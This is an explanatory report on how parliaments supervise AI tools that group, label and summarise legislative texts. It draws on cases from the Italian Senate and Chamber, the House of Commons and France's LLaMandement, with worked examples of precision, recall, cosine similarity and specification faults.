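# Human supervision of AI outputs in parliaments: the faults technical safeguards miss and how to organise review

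## How legislatures use AI, and what supervising it means

Human supervision of AI in a parliament means that people check an AI system's output and correct the output, or the system, where either is wrong. Legislatures use these systems to sort documents by subject, group similar amendments, summarise bills and debates, and help write legal text. A law binds people through its exact wording, so a mistake in a label or summary can carry over into what members debate and vote on.

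The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, describes supervision as work for the users and managers of a system. They analyse its output for undesirable behaviour, biases in the data that nobody noticed during development, and signs that the rules set at that stage need to change. Software can help a good deal with detecting undesirable behaviour but much less with judging whether the rules are right, because a system can follow a bad rule perfectly.

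### AI along the path of a bill

Legislative procedures differ between countries but follow a similar outline. A member or a government asks for a bill and drafters write it. The chamber registers the text and sends it to a committee. Members propose amendments, which staff sort and put in order. The chamber then debates and votes, and staff merge the successful amendments into the final text. AI now appears at each of these stages, judging by the IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025), a collection in which parliaments describe systems for their own use.

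At the drafting stage, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has one tool that routes each member's request for a new bill to a group of lawmaking experts, and another that retrieves related documents for the expert who takes on the request. Chile's Chamber of Deputies describes a drafting assistant that combines several narrower assistants, including one that determines whether a bill is admissible and one that identifies the type of quorum required by the constitution and other legal rules. The Italian Senate has one tool that helps staff draft amendments and another that checks bills against the official drafting rules.

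Classifiers label texts by subject so that people can find them and send them to the right place. The Italian Chamber of Deputies and the European Parliament label documents with terms from EuroVoc, the EU's standard subject vocabulary. Brazil's Federal Senate uses a tool that sorts budget amendments into spending categories based only on the justification, the passage in which the sponsor explains the amendment.

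A contested bill can attract hundreds of amendments or more, and legislatures use AI tools to work out how these relate to one another. The Italian Chamber computes similarity scores between amendments, and Brazil's Chamber groups them by meaning. Both houses of the Italian parliament describe tools that arrange amendments in voting order. The order matters because adopting one amendment may make a later one pointless or contradictory.

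During debates, speech recognition produces draft transcripts in Estonia, Israel, Canada and elsewhere. The Italian Chamber uses large language models (programs that generate text from patterns learned from large collections of writing) to produce summary notes on bills. AI plays a smaller part in voting. Bahrain's Council of Representatives describes a system that tracks attendance and calculates the quorum in real time. After the vote, an Italian Senate tool generates the amended version of a law and shows it beside the old one.

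This evidence shows what parliaments want from AI more than what they get. The IPU warns that a use case describes how a system should work and is not a study of a real implementation. The IPU's *The role of AI in parliaments*, a guideline for parliamentary leaders, reports that only a small number of parliaments are developing applications in some areas, while many other areas remain unexplored or at the pilot stage.

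### The scale of use

About 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary data for the World e-Parliament Report 2026, the IPU's survey of digital technology in legislatures. The figure appears in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a summary of a meeting in Rome that May. The final report, which the IPU launched in November, is based on answers from 118 chambers in 89 countries, according to the political scientist Rey (2026) in *Governance, Data, Technology*. The IPU counts 269 parliamentary chambers in the world, so more than half did not take part, and chambers with an active digital programme probably had more reason to answer. The percentage also doesn't distinguish a chamber with one transcription tool from a chamber with a dozen systems.

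COSAC (2026), the conference of parliamentary committees for EU affairs, received 36 responses to its survey of EU parliaments by February 2026. Seventeen respondents used commercial or externally developed tools and 12 had tools built in-house; these groups may overlap because respondents could give several answers. Drafting or summarising documents was the most common purpose (18 respondents), ahead of research and information retrieval (16) and translation (14). The most common concern was accuracy or reliability, which 26 respondents named as a main challenge or risk. Twenty-four reported time savings in drafting or research, but COSAC did not count the hours saved, so it is unclear how much of that time staff then spend on checking.

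Parliaments' maturity in AI lags well behind their use of it. Albin (2026), of the German Bundestag, describes an initiative that identified around 180 possible uses of AI there between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Yet the IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports that when organisers polled participants at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, none claimed to have reached an advanced stage.

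Legislatures often add responsibility for AI to somebody's existing job. Ten of COSAC's respondents had a dedicated AI team, 15 had given the task to an existing department, three were considering a team or designated staff, and eight had nobody. COSAC also asked what these people mainly do and listed five options: coordinating or developing tools, following developments in AI, writing guidelines, training staff, and advising members and committees. Checking what the tools produce was not listed, although respondents could add other roles and seven did.

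These surveys also miss a good deal of AI use. Senior officials from 23 parliaments attended the Rome meeting, and the IPU found from their discussions that much AI use is informal and undeclared. Staff and members use personal accounts, and some members buy tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract with the institution. Parliaments can't supervise these outputs if they don't know that an AI system produced them.

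### Technical safeguards

A technical safeguard is an automatic or engineering check on an AI system. Five kinds are common.

- A test set is a collection of inputs for which people have written down the right answers in advance. Developers run the system on the inputs and count how often its answers match.
- A threshold is a cut-off score. A similarity threshold, for instance, is the score above which software treats two texts as the same or related.
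- Retrieval from official sources means that the system first searches a trusted database and then composes its answer from the documents it finds there. A question about the stage a bill has reached then gets an answer from the parliament's own records, where a general chatbot would have to guess.
- Citation and format checkers look up each cited law to confirm that it exists, and test whether a document has the numbering and structure that the chamber's publishing software requires.
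- Error monitoring tracks a running system for crashes, empty outputs, slow responses or a sudden jump in the number of items it flags.

These checks are useful, for example when a parliament has to replace its AI model. One parliament at the Rome meeting had just had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice because the provider had switched off its model. A good test set makes this much easier, since staff can run the old questions through the new model and compare the results.

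Two fractions summarise most test results. Precision is the share of flagged items that the tool was right to flag. Recall is the share of items the tool should have flagged that it did flag.

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all items the tool should have flagged

Suppose members table 1,000 amendments, of which 48 duplicate an earlier one. A tool flags 50 amendments as duplicates and is right about 36 of them. Its precision is 36/50, or 72%, and its recall is 36/48, or 75%. The other 14 flags are false alarms, and the 12 duplicates it did not flag are missed cases, or false negatives. A higher similarity threshold would usually remove some false alarms but lead to more missed cases.

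False alarms are much easier to find than missed cases. A clerk who reads the 50 flagged amendments will find all 14 false alarms in the course of normal work, but someone has to search the 950 unflagged amendments to find the 12 missed cases. An office that checks only what its software flags can therefore measure the software's precision well but not its recall.

### Faults in the specification

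Each of these safeguards compares an output with a reference answer, a cut-off, a database, a template or a normal range. If that standard is wrong, an output that meets it still passes. A specification fault is an error in what the system was told or trained to do, so the system works as designed but gives a wrong result.

In an invented example, a committee wants a list of the duties that a bill creates, and developers build a tool that finds every sentence containing "shall". The bill has 30 such sentences, most of them about what employers shall record, report or pay. A clause near the end reads, "Sections 3 to 9 do not apply to employers with fewer than ten staff." Half of the employers in the country have fewer than ten staff. The tool misses the clause because it does not contain "shall", and the committee receives a list of 30 duties that appear to bind everyone.

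The list passes every check. Precision and recall are both 100% against a test set in which people have marked each "shall". The text came from the official version of the bill, the section numbers exist, the format is valid, and nothing crashed. But the list is wrong about legal effect (what a text changes in the law), even though its wording is accurate. The mistake is in the operational logic, the rule that turns the input into the output, which here rests on the assumption that finding the duties also identifies whom they bind.

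Software can test for crashes and corrupted files because everyone agrees beforehand that a program should return an answer and a file should open. Technical checks catch these failures faster and more reliably than people do, so looking for them would waste a lawyer's time.

Poor performance after launch is a separate problem. Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?*, an editorial on AI in legislatures, uses the term "deployment bias" for a system that works well in a test environment but badly in the real world. Fresh test cases from live work can expose this because the system's score drops. The "shall" tool in the example, by contrast, would still score 100% on every new bill.

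Once somebody has noticed the missing exemption, developers can add exempting clauses to the test set, and an automatic check will catch that omission from then on. A second tool with a different design might also produce a different list, which would alert staff that something needs a closer look. But the new reference answer has to come from a person who knows what the list is for and has read the bill with that purpose in mind. Any automatic check is therefore limited by the reference answers it uses, and human review is valuable partly because it supplies better ones.

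Real designs contain similar choices. The Brazilian Senate's classifier for budget amendments reads only the sponsor's justification, which in most cases is presumably a good guide to where the money goes. If the justification doesn't match the amendment, though, the tool could mislabel the amendment even when its label fits the justification. The Italian Senate's sequencing tool is meant to find the "most efficient" voting order, so someone has to decide what efficiency means when two orders would leave different amendments standing. Neither example is a known failure, but reviewers would need to check both points, which a test score would not reveal.

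### Three forms of supervision and their cost

The IPU distinguishes three forms of human supervision. With a human-in-the-loop, a person mediates every decision the system makes. With a human-on-the-loop, people can intervene while the system is in development, and once it is running they monitor it and step in when necessary. Human-in-command is the broadest form. People consider the system's economic, social, legal and ethical effects as well as its immediate functioning, and may ask the public for its view. For a parliament, this includes deciding whether to use a system at all, and for what.

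The IPU does not estimate the staff hours these forms of supervision require, but it notes that a human-in-the-loop is not always feasible where a system handles a high volume of data. Suppose again that a bill attracts 1,000 amendments and a tool writes a one-line summary of each. A clerk who spends three minutes on every summary needs 50 hours, and can check only that each one reads well and cites the right article. To check whether a summary states the legal effect, the clerk must open the law that the amendment changes. At 20 minutes each, this takes 333 hours, or about nine working weeks for one person, which committees seldom have. Clerks are therefore likely to approve each summary in three minutes or less, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes this worse. The "shall" list is then approved even though the chamber formally has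 a human in the loop.

Monitoring takes less staff time, but most errors reach readers. Fully checking 100 summaries at 20 minutes each takes 33 hours, plus the time somebody spends watching alarms and reading complaints. If one in 50 of a bill's 1,000 summaries is wrong, there are 20 wrong summaries, and the 100 checked ones will contain about two of them. Specification faults are a partial exception, because the same rule tends to go wrong in the same way wherever the same situation arises. A reviewer who finds one ignored exemption and works out why it was ignored can then search for the others, which would stay in place if the reviewer corrected only that summary.

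Being in command of a system takes about the same time however many outputs it produces. Four senior people who meet for half a day each quarter to review one system spend about 64 hours a year on it, whether it handles a hundred amendments or a hundred thousand. Their time is expensive, and they depend on what reviewers tell them. Elected members have a claim to be among these senior people, since they answer for what the chamber decides. But accountability in parliaments' AI governance "remains largely unaddressed", according to the final World e-Parliament Report, as quoted by Rey.

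No chamber can supervise every use of AI closely, so people disagree about where close supervision should go. Mark Egge, a speaker at a summit of US state legislatures in July 2026, argued that blanket human-in-the-loop requirements are becoming outdated and that the amount of review should grow with the stakes of the decision. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, reports this argument and expects it to lead to less mandatory review each year as systems build a track record. Rey contrasts it with a framework from the POPVOX Foundation, which publishes Rey's newsletter. The framework permanently reserves voting, signing and authenticating the official record for humans, and lets the use of AI in tasks such as drafting vary with the stakes.

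Both positions assume that somebody can tell in advance which outputs have high stakes. This is easy for a vote or a signature, but much harder for a subject label or a group of amendments, which looks like clerical work until a member relies on it. A good track record can also mislead if it is based on a poor measure, as the "shall" tool's excellent record would be.

Officials at the Rome meeting distinguished between promising human oversight in a policy and building it into working processes. They were referring to AI agents, which carry out several steps without a person approving each one. The IPU concludes that before deploying an agent, a parliament must settle who will supervise it, how, and at what points in the workflow. The same questions apply to a tool that only sorts or summarises. Officials also raised a longer-term concern that AI is taking over the routine tasks through which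 junior staff have learned parliamentary procedure. A clerk who has never sorted amendments by hand will find it harder to notice that a tool has sorted them by the wrong rule.

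## Grouping and labelling texts in Italy and the House of Commons

### What the grouping of amendments decides

In the Italian Senate, the grouping of amendments helps determine which get their own vote. Under the chamber's rules, senators debate identical amendments together and vote on them once. Staff also look for very similar amendments, because one may absorb another, as Araco, Battistoni and colleagues explain in *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (2025), the Senate's own account of its AI tools. A broad amendment, once approved, absorbs any later one whose meaning it includes and precludes any later one that conflicts with it, so the later amendment can drop out without a vote.

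Grouping also helps counter obstruction. Opposition parties sometimes table huge numbers of amendments that differ in only a few words, to slow a bill down. The Senate responds with a practice known as the kangaroo, voting on one amendment and jumping over the others like it. Casa Italiana NYU's *"Kangaroo" Has Senate Hopping* describes a series of amendments that cut the number of senators by fifty at a time. The practice reduced the dozen or so proposals to two, so a senator who favoured one of the other figures presumably could not vote for it.

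Senators voted on 713,263 amendments between May 2001 and June 2025, according to Araco and colleagues. That total excludes the 82,730,460 amendments to one constitutional bill that the Senate received on a single day in September 2015, all generated by an algorithm. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, rejected nearly all of them six days later because nobody could have examined so many. In *Automated Clustering of Similar Amendments*, Notarstefano (2016) called this kind of flood a denial-of-service attack on the Senate and explained how the software produces it. The user writes a template with alternatives at several points, and the program generates every combination. Twenty points with two alternatives each give more than a million texts.

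Texts from one template share nearly all their words, so counting shared words finds them well. The method is riskier when people have deliberately written amendments that differ in one important word. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, warn that a chamber may overlook a proposal if software groups amendments that are similar in wording but different in impact, or separates amendments that are different in wording but similar in impact. They call grouping a "quasi-core" use of AI, on the border between supporting a decision and being part of it. Verrigno (2026), in *Quando il Parlamento incontra la "tecnica"*, argues that such software radically changes the amendment as an institution of parliamentary procedure. How far that is true depends on how closely staff read the groups before accepting them.

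### From words to groups

The Senate developed its grouping tool, Similis, in 2021 with a legal informatics institute of Italy's National Research Council. Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate*, write that similar amendments are ideally those with the same effect on the bill. In practice, they used a four-step method to find texts that are nearly the same.

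1. The software splits each amendment into words and numbers. It drops very common words (stop words), such as "the" and "of", and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "deletes" and "deleted" count as one word.
2. It counts how often each remaining word occurs. This list of counts, called a vector, now stands for the amendment.
3. It compares the vectors of each pair of amendments and calculates a score, the cosine similarity. The score is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.
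4. It merges the most similar amendments into groups, step by step. A group can grow only as long as its two least similar members still score at least 0.8, which is the similarity threshold.

If a₁, a₂ and so on are the word counts of the first text, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those of the second, the score is:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Suppose clause 6 of a bill reads, "A fishing licence costs 40 euros. Pensioners pay half." One senator tables this amendment: "At the end of clause 6, add: 'The council may raise the fee each year.'" Another tables the same text with "may not" in place of "may". Without "at", "the", "of" and "each", the first amendment has nine words, each used once. The second has the same nine and "not". The similarity is 9 ÷ (√9 × √10), or 0.95, so the software groups the two amendments together, although one lets the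 council raise the fee and the other forbids it.

The real score could be even higher. Agnoloni and colleagues used the standard Italian stop words from NLTK, a programming toolkit, and that list includes "non" ("not"). A tool that drops "not" before counting the words gives this pair a similarity of exactly 1.

Suppose two other senators want pensioners to pay the full 40 euros. One writes, "Delete the second sentence of clause 6." The other writes, "In clause 6, replace 'Pensioners pay half' with 'Pensioners pay the full fee'." Both amendments have the same effect, but after the software drops the stop words, they share only "clause" and "6". Their similarity is 2 ÷ (√5 × √14), or 0.24, far below the threshold. If nobody notices the connection, the chamber may reject the first amendment and then have to vote on the same question again.

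A clerk who opens the first group will see the "not" at once because the texts are so short, but it would be much easier to miss in two amendments of 500 words each. The Senate's amendment software also has a bar showing how close to identical the texts in a group are. For such a pair the bar would be almost full, which would encourage the clerk to skim texts that need careful reading.

### How well the software agrees with Senate staff

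Agnoloni and colleagues tested the method on the amendments to two bills in committee. Act 1248 had 30 articles and 1,247 amendments, and Act 2272 had 19 articles and 659 amendments. Committee staff first grouped both collections by hand. They left 39% of the first collection and 37% of the second ungrouped because no other amendment was similar enough, and most of their groups contained only two or three amendments. The researchers then compared the software's groups with the staff's.

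They measured agreement in two ways. The Rand index takes every possible pair of amendments and counts how often the software and the staff agree on whether the two belong together. Most pairs do not, so even a random grouping would agree with the staff much of the time. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (Rand index − Rand index expected by chance) ÷ (1 − Rand index expected by chance)

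The other measure, adjusted mutual information (AMI), shows how much knowing one grouping helps to predict the other, also corrected for chance. Both measures are 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for random ones. Agnoloni and colleagues give more weight to AMI because it suits small groups of uneven size.

The software agreed with the staff almost perfectly on Act 2272, with an AMI and an ARI of 0.95. It did much worse on Act 1248, with an AMI of 0.71 and an ARI of 0.35. Many of the errors involved short amendments that differ only in which part of the bill they change. For example, one amendment reads "In paragraph 1, letter s), delete number 2)", and another is identical except that it deletes number 3. Without stop words, each has seven words and numbers, six of which are the same, so the similarity is 0.86.

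Another wrong group consisted of amendments that all read "Delete the article." Their texts were identical because the Senate stores the article number separately, but each amendment would remove a different part of the bill. A group of ten such amendments contains 45 wrong pairs, which probably helps explain why the ARI was so low.

The software also missed some groups that the staff had made. In one case, two amendments replaced an exemption from public procurement law with a duty to comply with it. One of them also deleted another phrase, and the extra words appear to have pushed the score below the threshold. The staff used judgement in grouping these two, since their effects were not quite the same. Agnoloni and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no single correct grouping to test against.

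The researchers then tried to fix the errors with Linkoln, a program that recognises legal citations. It replaced each reference to a part of the bill with a single code. If "paragraph 1, letter s), number 2)" becomes one code, the two deletions above share only the word "delete", and their similarity falls from 0.86 to 0.5. Separately, they added the number of the amended article to each text.

| Method | Bill | AMI | ARI |
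|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts alone | Act 2272 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Word counts alone | Act 1248 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Article number added | Act 1248 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| References turned into codes | Act 1248 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Both changes | Act 1248 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The codes helped a great deal on Act 1248 but made almost no difference on Act 2272, which had few amendments of this type. Adding the article number solved the problem of the "Delete the article" groups, as Agnoloni and colleagues point out, but did not improve the scores. The version without the article number scored best, although all its "Delete the article" amendments still have the same text. An office that chose the highest-scoring version would therefore keep this error.

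A likely reason is that staff sometimes want to group amendments that make the same change to different articles, and adding the article number separates them. Identically worded amendments may or may not belong together, depending on what they would do to the bill, so no fixed rule about article numbers works in both cases.

The scores may also slightly overstate how well the software performs. Agnoloni and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold by experiment and do not describe a separate set of amendments held back to test it.

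Later work tried to compare the meaning of amendments as well as their wording. In *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings*, Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues (2024) built CLAMSE, a system in which a language model turns each amendment into 768 numbers that reflect its words in context, so two texts with different vocabulary can still have similar numbers. On the amendments to Act 1248, CLAMSE reached an AMI of 0.73 and an ARI of 0.59, compared with 0.71 and 0.35 for Similis.

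This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Sajeva and colleagues seem to have compared new results with old scores measured against a different reference. The Similis scores match the 2022 results to the fifth decimal place, but the reference had since changed from 1,247 amendments in 751 groups to 1,261 in 664, counting ungrouped amendments as groups of one. Second, they compared CLAMSE only with plain word counts, not with the version that turns citations into codes, which had scored 0.87 and 0.83. Judging by these figures, better handling of citations helped more than a better representation of meaning.

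CLAMSE cuts off any amendment after 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which affected about 3% of amendments. It also ignores the article number, so it too can group identical texts that change different articles. As an automatic quality check, the system tries five language models and keeps the result whose groups are most compact and best separated. That result ranked only third of the five in agreement with the staff.

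None of this makes sorting by hand a better option. One bill, Act 2448, had about 6,665 amendments, or 22 million possible pairs. Similis processes thousands of amendments in seconds on an ordinary computer, and Araco and colleagues report that it has significantly reduced the time this work takes, though they do not give a figure in hours. They also note that checking so many amendments by hand is prone to error. Neither group measured how many similar amendments staff miss without the tool, so it is unclear whether the total number of errors has gone up or down.

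According to Araco and colleagues, nobody in the Senate may use AI-generated content until a person has validated it. In the IPU's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* (2024), the Senate says that a member of staff reviews the tool's groups to ensure that "they meet the chosen similarity metric" and are logical. The "may" and "may not" pair would pass the first check, because that check compares the output with the tool's own rule. The second would catch the pair, provided that the reviewer reads both texts for their effect. The Senate's criteria for success are stable groups, a metric that users understand and high user satisfaction, but not a rate of missed cases.

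The Chamber of Deputies is more modest about its own tool in IPU's *Computation of amendment similarity scores* (2024), which says the aim is to generate evidence about which amendments are alike and to what degree. A score presented as evidence leaves the clerk with more of the decision, but also more of the work, than a ready-made group does.

Senators are a further check on wrong groups, because someone whose amendment is about to be dropped has good reason to complain, if they notice in time. They are less likely to report missed duplicates. A senator whose amendment duplicates another loses nothing when the chamber votes on it separately, and may even welcome the delay.

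### Labels at the Chamber of Deputies

A committee may discover a wrong group within days, when it votes. A wrong label can stay in an archive for years.

The Chamber of Deputies began to use AI in the 1990s, first to label parliamentary acts by subject, mainly members' questions to the government and motions that guide its policy. According to Camera dei deputati's *Utilizzare l'intelligenza artificiale a supporto del lavoro parlamentare* (2024), developers trained a model and people checked its labels. The Chamber refined the process until it became completely automatic, and the labels now feed specialised databases on its website. The Chamber does not give an accuracy figure for the model or explain how much agreement between model and staff it required before it ended the check.

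It is also unclear whether the check has ended. Elsewhere in the same report, the Chamber states that people still verify the quality and appropriateness of its AI systems' output before release. In a description the Chamber gave the IPU in May 2024, users accept or change the labels that a model suggests. That description may refer to a newer system, since the Chamber was then developing a prototype with the University of Udine. Members who rely on the databases would need to know which description applies to which labels.

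According to the IPU description, one of the Chamber's criteria for success is the percentage of acts whose labels users leave unchanged. If users changed the labels of 50 acts out of 1,000 in January and 10 out of 1,000 in June, the measure would rise from 95% to 99%. The model may have improved, or users may have started to click "accept" without reading. The measure can't distinguish between the two, and it would reach 100% if users stopped checking altogether.

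Full automation can also pass mistakes on to later models. The Chamber's system learns from a database of existing documents and their labels. If the system adds labels to that database without human review and developers then retrain it on the result, the training data will include the old model's mistakes as correct answers.

The Senate has kept people involved in labelling. In 1992 its staff began to label every article of every bill with terms from TeSeo, a subject vocabulary of more than 3,000 terms. In 2021 the Senate and Roma Tre University built a system that learned from 24,000 articles that staff had labelled over twenty years. It suggests labels, including rare ones, and officials validate them before publication. Araco and colleagues say that the system has made the work much faster and more accurate, and that it gives younger staff access to their predecessors' experience. But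 the model has also learned from inconsistent labels because, as they note, different people label texts differently, especially with a large vocabulary.

A missing label is a missed case that is particularly hard to notice. Suppose a member searches for all questions about asbestos in schools and finds 40, but the model has labelled ten more only as "public buildings". Nothing in the search results shows that the other ten exist, and the member may tell a committee that 40 is the complete number. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a system that labels its website content automatically. Staff can correct wrong labels afterwards, and the Chamber plans periodic accuracy checks. It also expects that getting users to report errors will be difficult, and users can only report the errors they come across.

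### Why such models misread law

Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues at the University of Bologna explain in *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (2024) why systems that learn from text make mistakes with legislation. Several of their reasons apply directly to grouping and labelling.

- **Citations look alike.** "Art. 3" and "art. 13" are almost the same on the page, but the two articles may have nothing in common. If two amendments of twelve different words differ only in the article number, their word-count similarity is 0.92.
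- **The cited text is missing.** Laws often leave definitions, exceptions and penalties to other laws. An amendment that replaces "five" with "ten" in another act may double a fine or a prison sentence, and only the other act shows which.
- **Repealed acts count as much as those in force.** A model learns from how often things occur, so the language of an old code can outweigh that of its replacement simply because there is more of it. Palmirani and colleagues recommend giving texts weight according to their legal validity and dates.
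- **Connectors get lost.** A subsidy for firms that are "small and rural" reaches fewer firms than one for those that are "small or rural". The NLTK list of Italian stop words contains both "e" ("and") and "o" ("or"), so a tool that uses it drops both.
- **Drafting language changes.** Each legislature writes somewhat differently, and the political tone changes too. A model that learned from earlier bills may be less accurate with new ones.
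- **Some rules are not in the text.** They come from the constitution, the chamber's procedure or the ranking of legal sources. Two amendments do not normally state that the adoption of one would preclude the other, for example.

Palmirani and colleagues argue for these points from legal theory and do not test them, and some are more convincing today than others. The Senate's experiment strongly supports the point about citations, since turning references into codes raised the AMI on Act 1248 by 16 points. The point about connectors applies well to word counts, but Palmirani and colleagues made it about large language models in December 2024, and today's strongest models seldom confuse "and" with "or".

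Even an excellent model can't take account of a law or procedural custom it hasn't been given. The Italian Senate is trying to supply the missing laws for what Italians call silent amendments, which refer to so many other acts that they are almost impossible to understand. A tool called Linkoln identifies the acts that an amendment cites, and the acts that those cite in turn. A language model then receives the amendment with all these acts and drafts an explanation of the amendment's effects. Araco and colleagues warn that checking this draft may take as much effort as writing the explanation in the normal way.

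Palmirani and colleagues favour hybrid AI, which combines models that learn from data with written rules and with texts marked up for structure, dates and citations. This would deal with several of the problems they raise, including repealed acts, since the system could look up whether an act is still in force. But somebody has to write the rules, and a mistake in them would be another specification fault. They also say that Asimov AI, a project of Luiss University in Rome, can group texts with the same legal effect. The Senate ideally wants this kind of grouping, but Palmirani and colleagues report no test results for Asimov AI.

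### Repeated questions in the House of Commons

Members of the British House of Commons can put written questions to ministers. The House has rules about questions that ministers have already answered, so staff in the Table Office, which handles the questions, look for repeats. A new AI feature helps them by listing earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one.

In August 2026 Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative MP, asked the House of Commons Commission how it had assessed the feature's accuracy. Nick Smith, a Labour MP, replied for the Commission on 11 September, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). He said the Table Office finds the tool helpful for spotting questions with identical or nearly identical text. Staff still use older tools such as Parliamentary Search, and they decide themselves whether a question breaks the rules. The Table Office is happy to show the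 feature to any interested member.

Smith did not give an error rate or mention a test. Smith also did not explain how the tool calculates similarity, so 80% in the Commons and 0.8 in the Italian Senate may mean different things.

An invented example shows why an error rate would matter. Suppose members submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 are true repeats. The tool flags 40 questions, 35 of them correctly.

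| | Repeats | New questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 945 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The precision is 35/40, or 87.5%, and the recall is 35/50, or 70%. Staff who read the 40 flagged questions will find that the tool is right about 35 of them, and can fairly call it helpful. But they never see the 15 repeats it missed, so reviewing the flagged questions more carefully cannot raise the recall above 70%.

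The staff can't tell from the list that recall is 70%. If there had been 200 true repeats and the tool had flagged the same 40 questions, the list would have had the same five false alarms and the same precision, but recall would have been only 17.5%.

If the tool compares wording, the repeats it misses would mostly be reworded ones. One member might ask how many patients waited over a year for a hip replacement in 2025. Another might ask for the number of people whose hip operation that year took place more than twelve months after referral, which is much the same question but shares few words with the first. If the first member asks again with "2026" in place of "2025", the two texts are nearly identical but the question is new.

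There is still a good case for the Commons tool, because staff can catch its more serious type of error. A false alarm could stop a member from asking a legitimate question, but staff review everything the tool flags. When the tool misses a repeat, a government department probably answers the same question twice, which wastes some time. The tool also saves staff from searching for nearly identical questions by hand, a tedious task that software does well.

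Keeping the older search tools is a further safeguard, because a person can try different words for the same subject and may find some of the 15 repeats that the AI feature missed. But this works only if staff also search when the feature lists nothing. It is unclear from Smith's answer whether they do, and busy staff may come to treat an empty list as proof that a question is new. The Table Office could estimate how many repeats the feature misses by searching thoroughly for earlier versions of a random sample of unflagged questions, although the sample would have to be fairly large because only 15 of the 960 in the example are repeats.

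## Summarising amendments in France

The French tax administration tried out AI summaries on the 2024 budget bill, along with two simpler tools for handling amendments. A clerk can still read the full text of amendments that a tool has grouped or labelled, but people usually read a summary instead of the text. The person who decides may therefore never see a condition that the summary leaves out.

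### What the ministries needed

French officials write a bench memorandum on each amendment for the minister to take into the chamber. It opens with a short factual summary, then covers the cost, the government's position and the arguments for it. Ministries first agree their positions at a joint meeting. Officials have 24 to 48 hours to send in a table covering every amendment, according to *Peut-on compter sur l’intelligence artificielle ?*, a set of slides from the tax administration, the Directorate General of Public Finances (DGFiP). The 2024 budget bill attracted about 5,400 amendments at its first reading, averaging roughly two pages each, for a total of nearly 11,000 pages.

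The DGFiP built LLaMandement to speed up this work. In *LLaMandement*, Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues (2024) divide the work into three tasks, only one of which needs a language model.

The first is to send each amendment to the right office, which the DGFiP did with keyword rules. The software assigned 94% of the 5,400 amendments in under ten minutes. The DGFiP's slides give the share as 90–95%, "with 5–10% errors". Since these ranges add up to 100%, the errors may be amendments that the software could not assign. If they are amendments sent to the wrong office, there were 270 to 540 of them. An office will usually notice when it receives an amendment on a tax it doesn't handle, so these mistakes should be found quickly.

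Officials also look for similar earlier amendments so that they can reuse the summary and reply. The DGFiP used fuzzy matching for this, which compares the spelling of two texts, and found a counterpart for about one amendment in six. As with the Italian tools, two closely matching texts can still differ in a crucial word, and an official who reused the old summary would then describe the wrong amendment.

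The third task is to summarise each amendment in a sentence.

### How the DGFiP trained the model

Gesnouin and colleagues started from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta had released for others to adapt. They first gave the largest version, with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), an amendment and an instruction. In one variant, they included seven examples by lawyers in the instruction and asked for a neutral sentence that began with a verb, kept the legal vocabulary and included important figures. They did not ask for conditions or exceptions in this variant, though several of the examples contained them.

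They then trained two smaller versions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 15,397 amendments to bills from 2023, each paired with the summary from the minister's bench memorandum. The bills covered subjects from the budget to defence and green industry. The team removed pairs with missing or low-quality summaries, but a fluent summary that drops an exception doesn't look low-quality, and any that stayed in the data taught the models that such omissions were correct.

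The training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A language model consists largely of tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices, A and B, and adds their product, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor s:

adapted matrix = W + s × (B × A)

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. LLaMandement's added matrices, A and B, measure 64 on their shorter side, so together they would hold only 640,000 (2 × 5,000 × 64). For the whole 13-billion-parameter version, the team trained about 50 million numbers, or 0.4% of the model's size.

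### The 2024 evaluation

Ten experienced tax drafters gave marks from 0 to 10 to summaries of 30 selected amendments, without knowing who or what had written each summary. Gesnouin and colleagues averaged the marks and converted them to marks out of 20. They compared their models' summaries with those written by officials the previous year and those produced by Llama 2 and two older language models, T5 and mT5.

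| Source of the summaries | Average mark out of 20 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| mT5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), no examples | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), with examples | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement (7 billion) | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement (13 billion) | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| Officials | 16.5 | 5.2 |

Gesnouin and colleagues conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model comes close to human editors. The DGFiP's slides give the model a score of 15.8 and do not explain the difference. With either score, the training did not clearly beat a good instruction, since the 70-billion-parameter model scored 15.5 without that training when given examples. The training did allow a much smaller and cheaper model to do about as well.

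Thirty amendments are too few to measure the gap between the model and the officials precisely. If the standard deviations describe differences between amendments, the 1.4-point gap has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the model could be as good as the officials or four points worse. The drafters were also marking their own and their colleagues' work, and may have recognised some of it.

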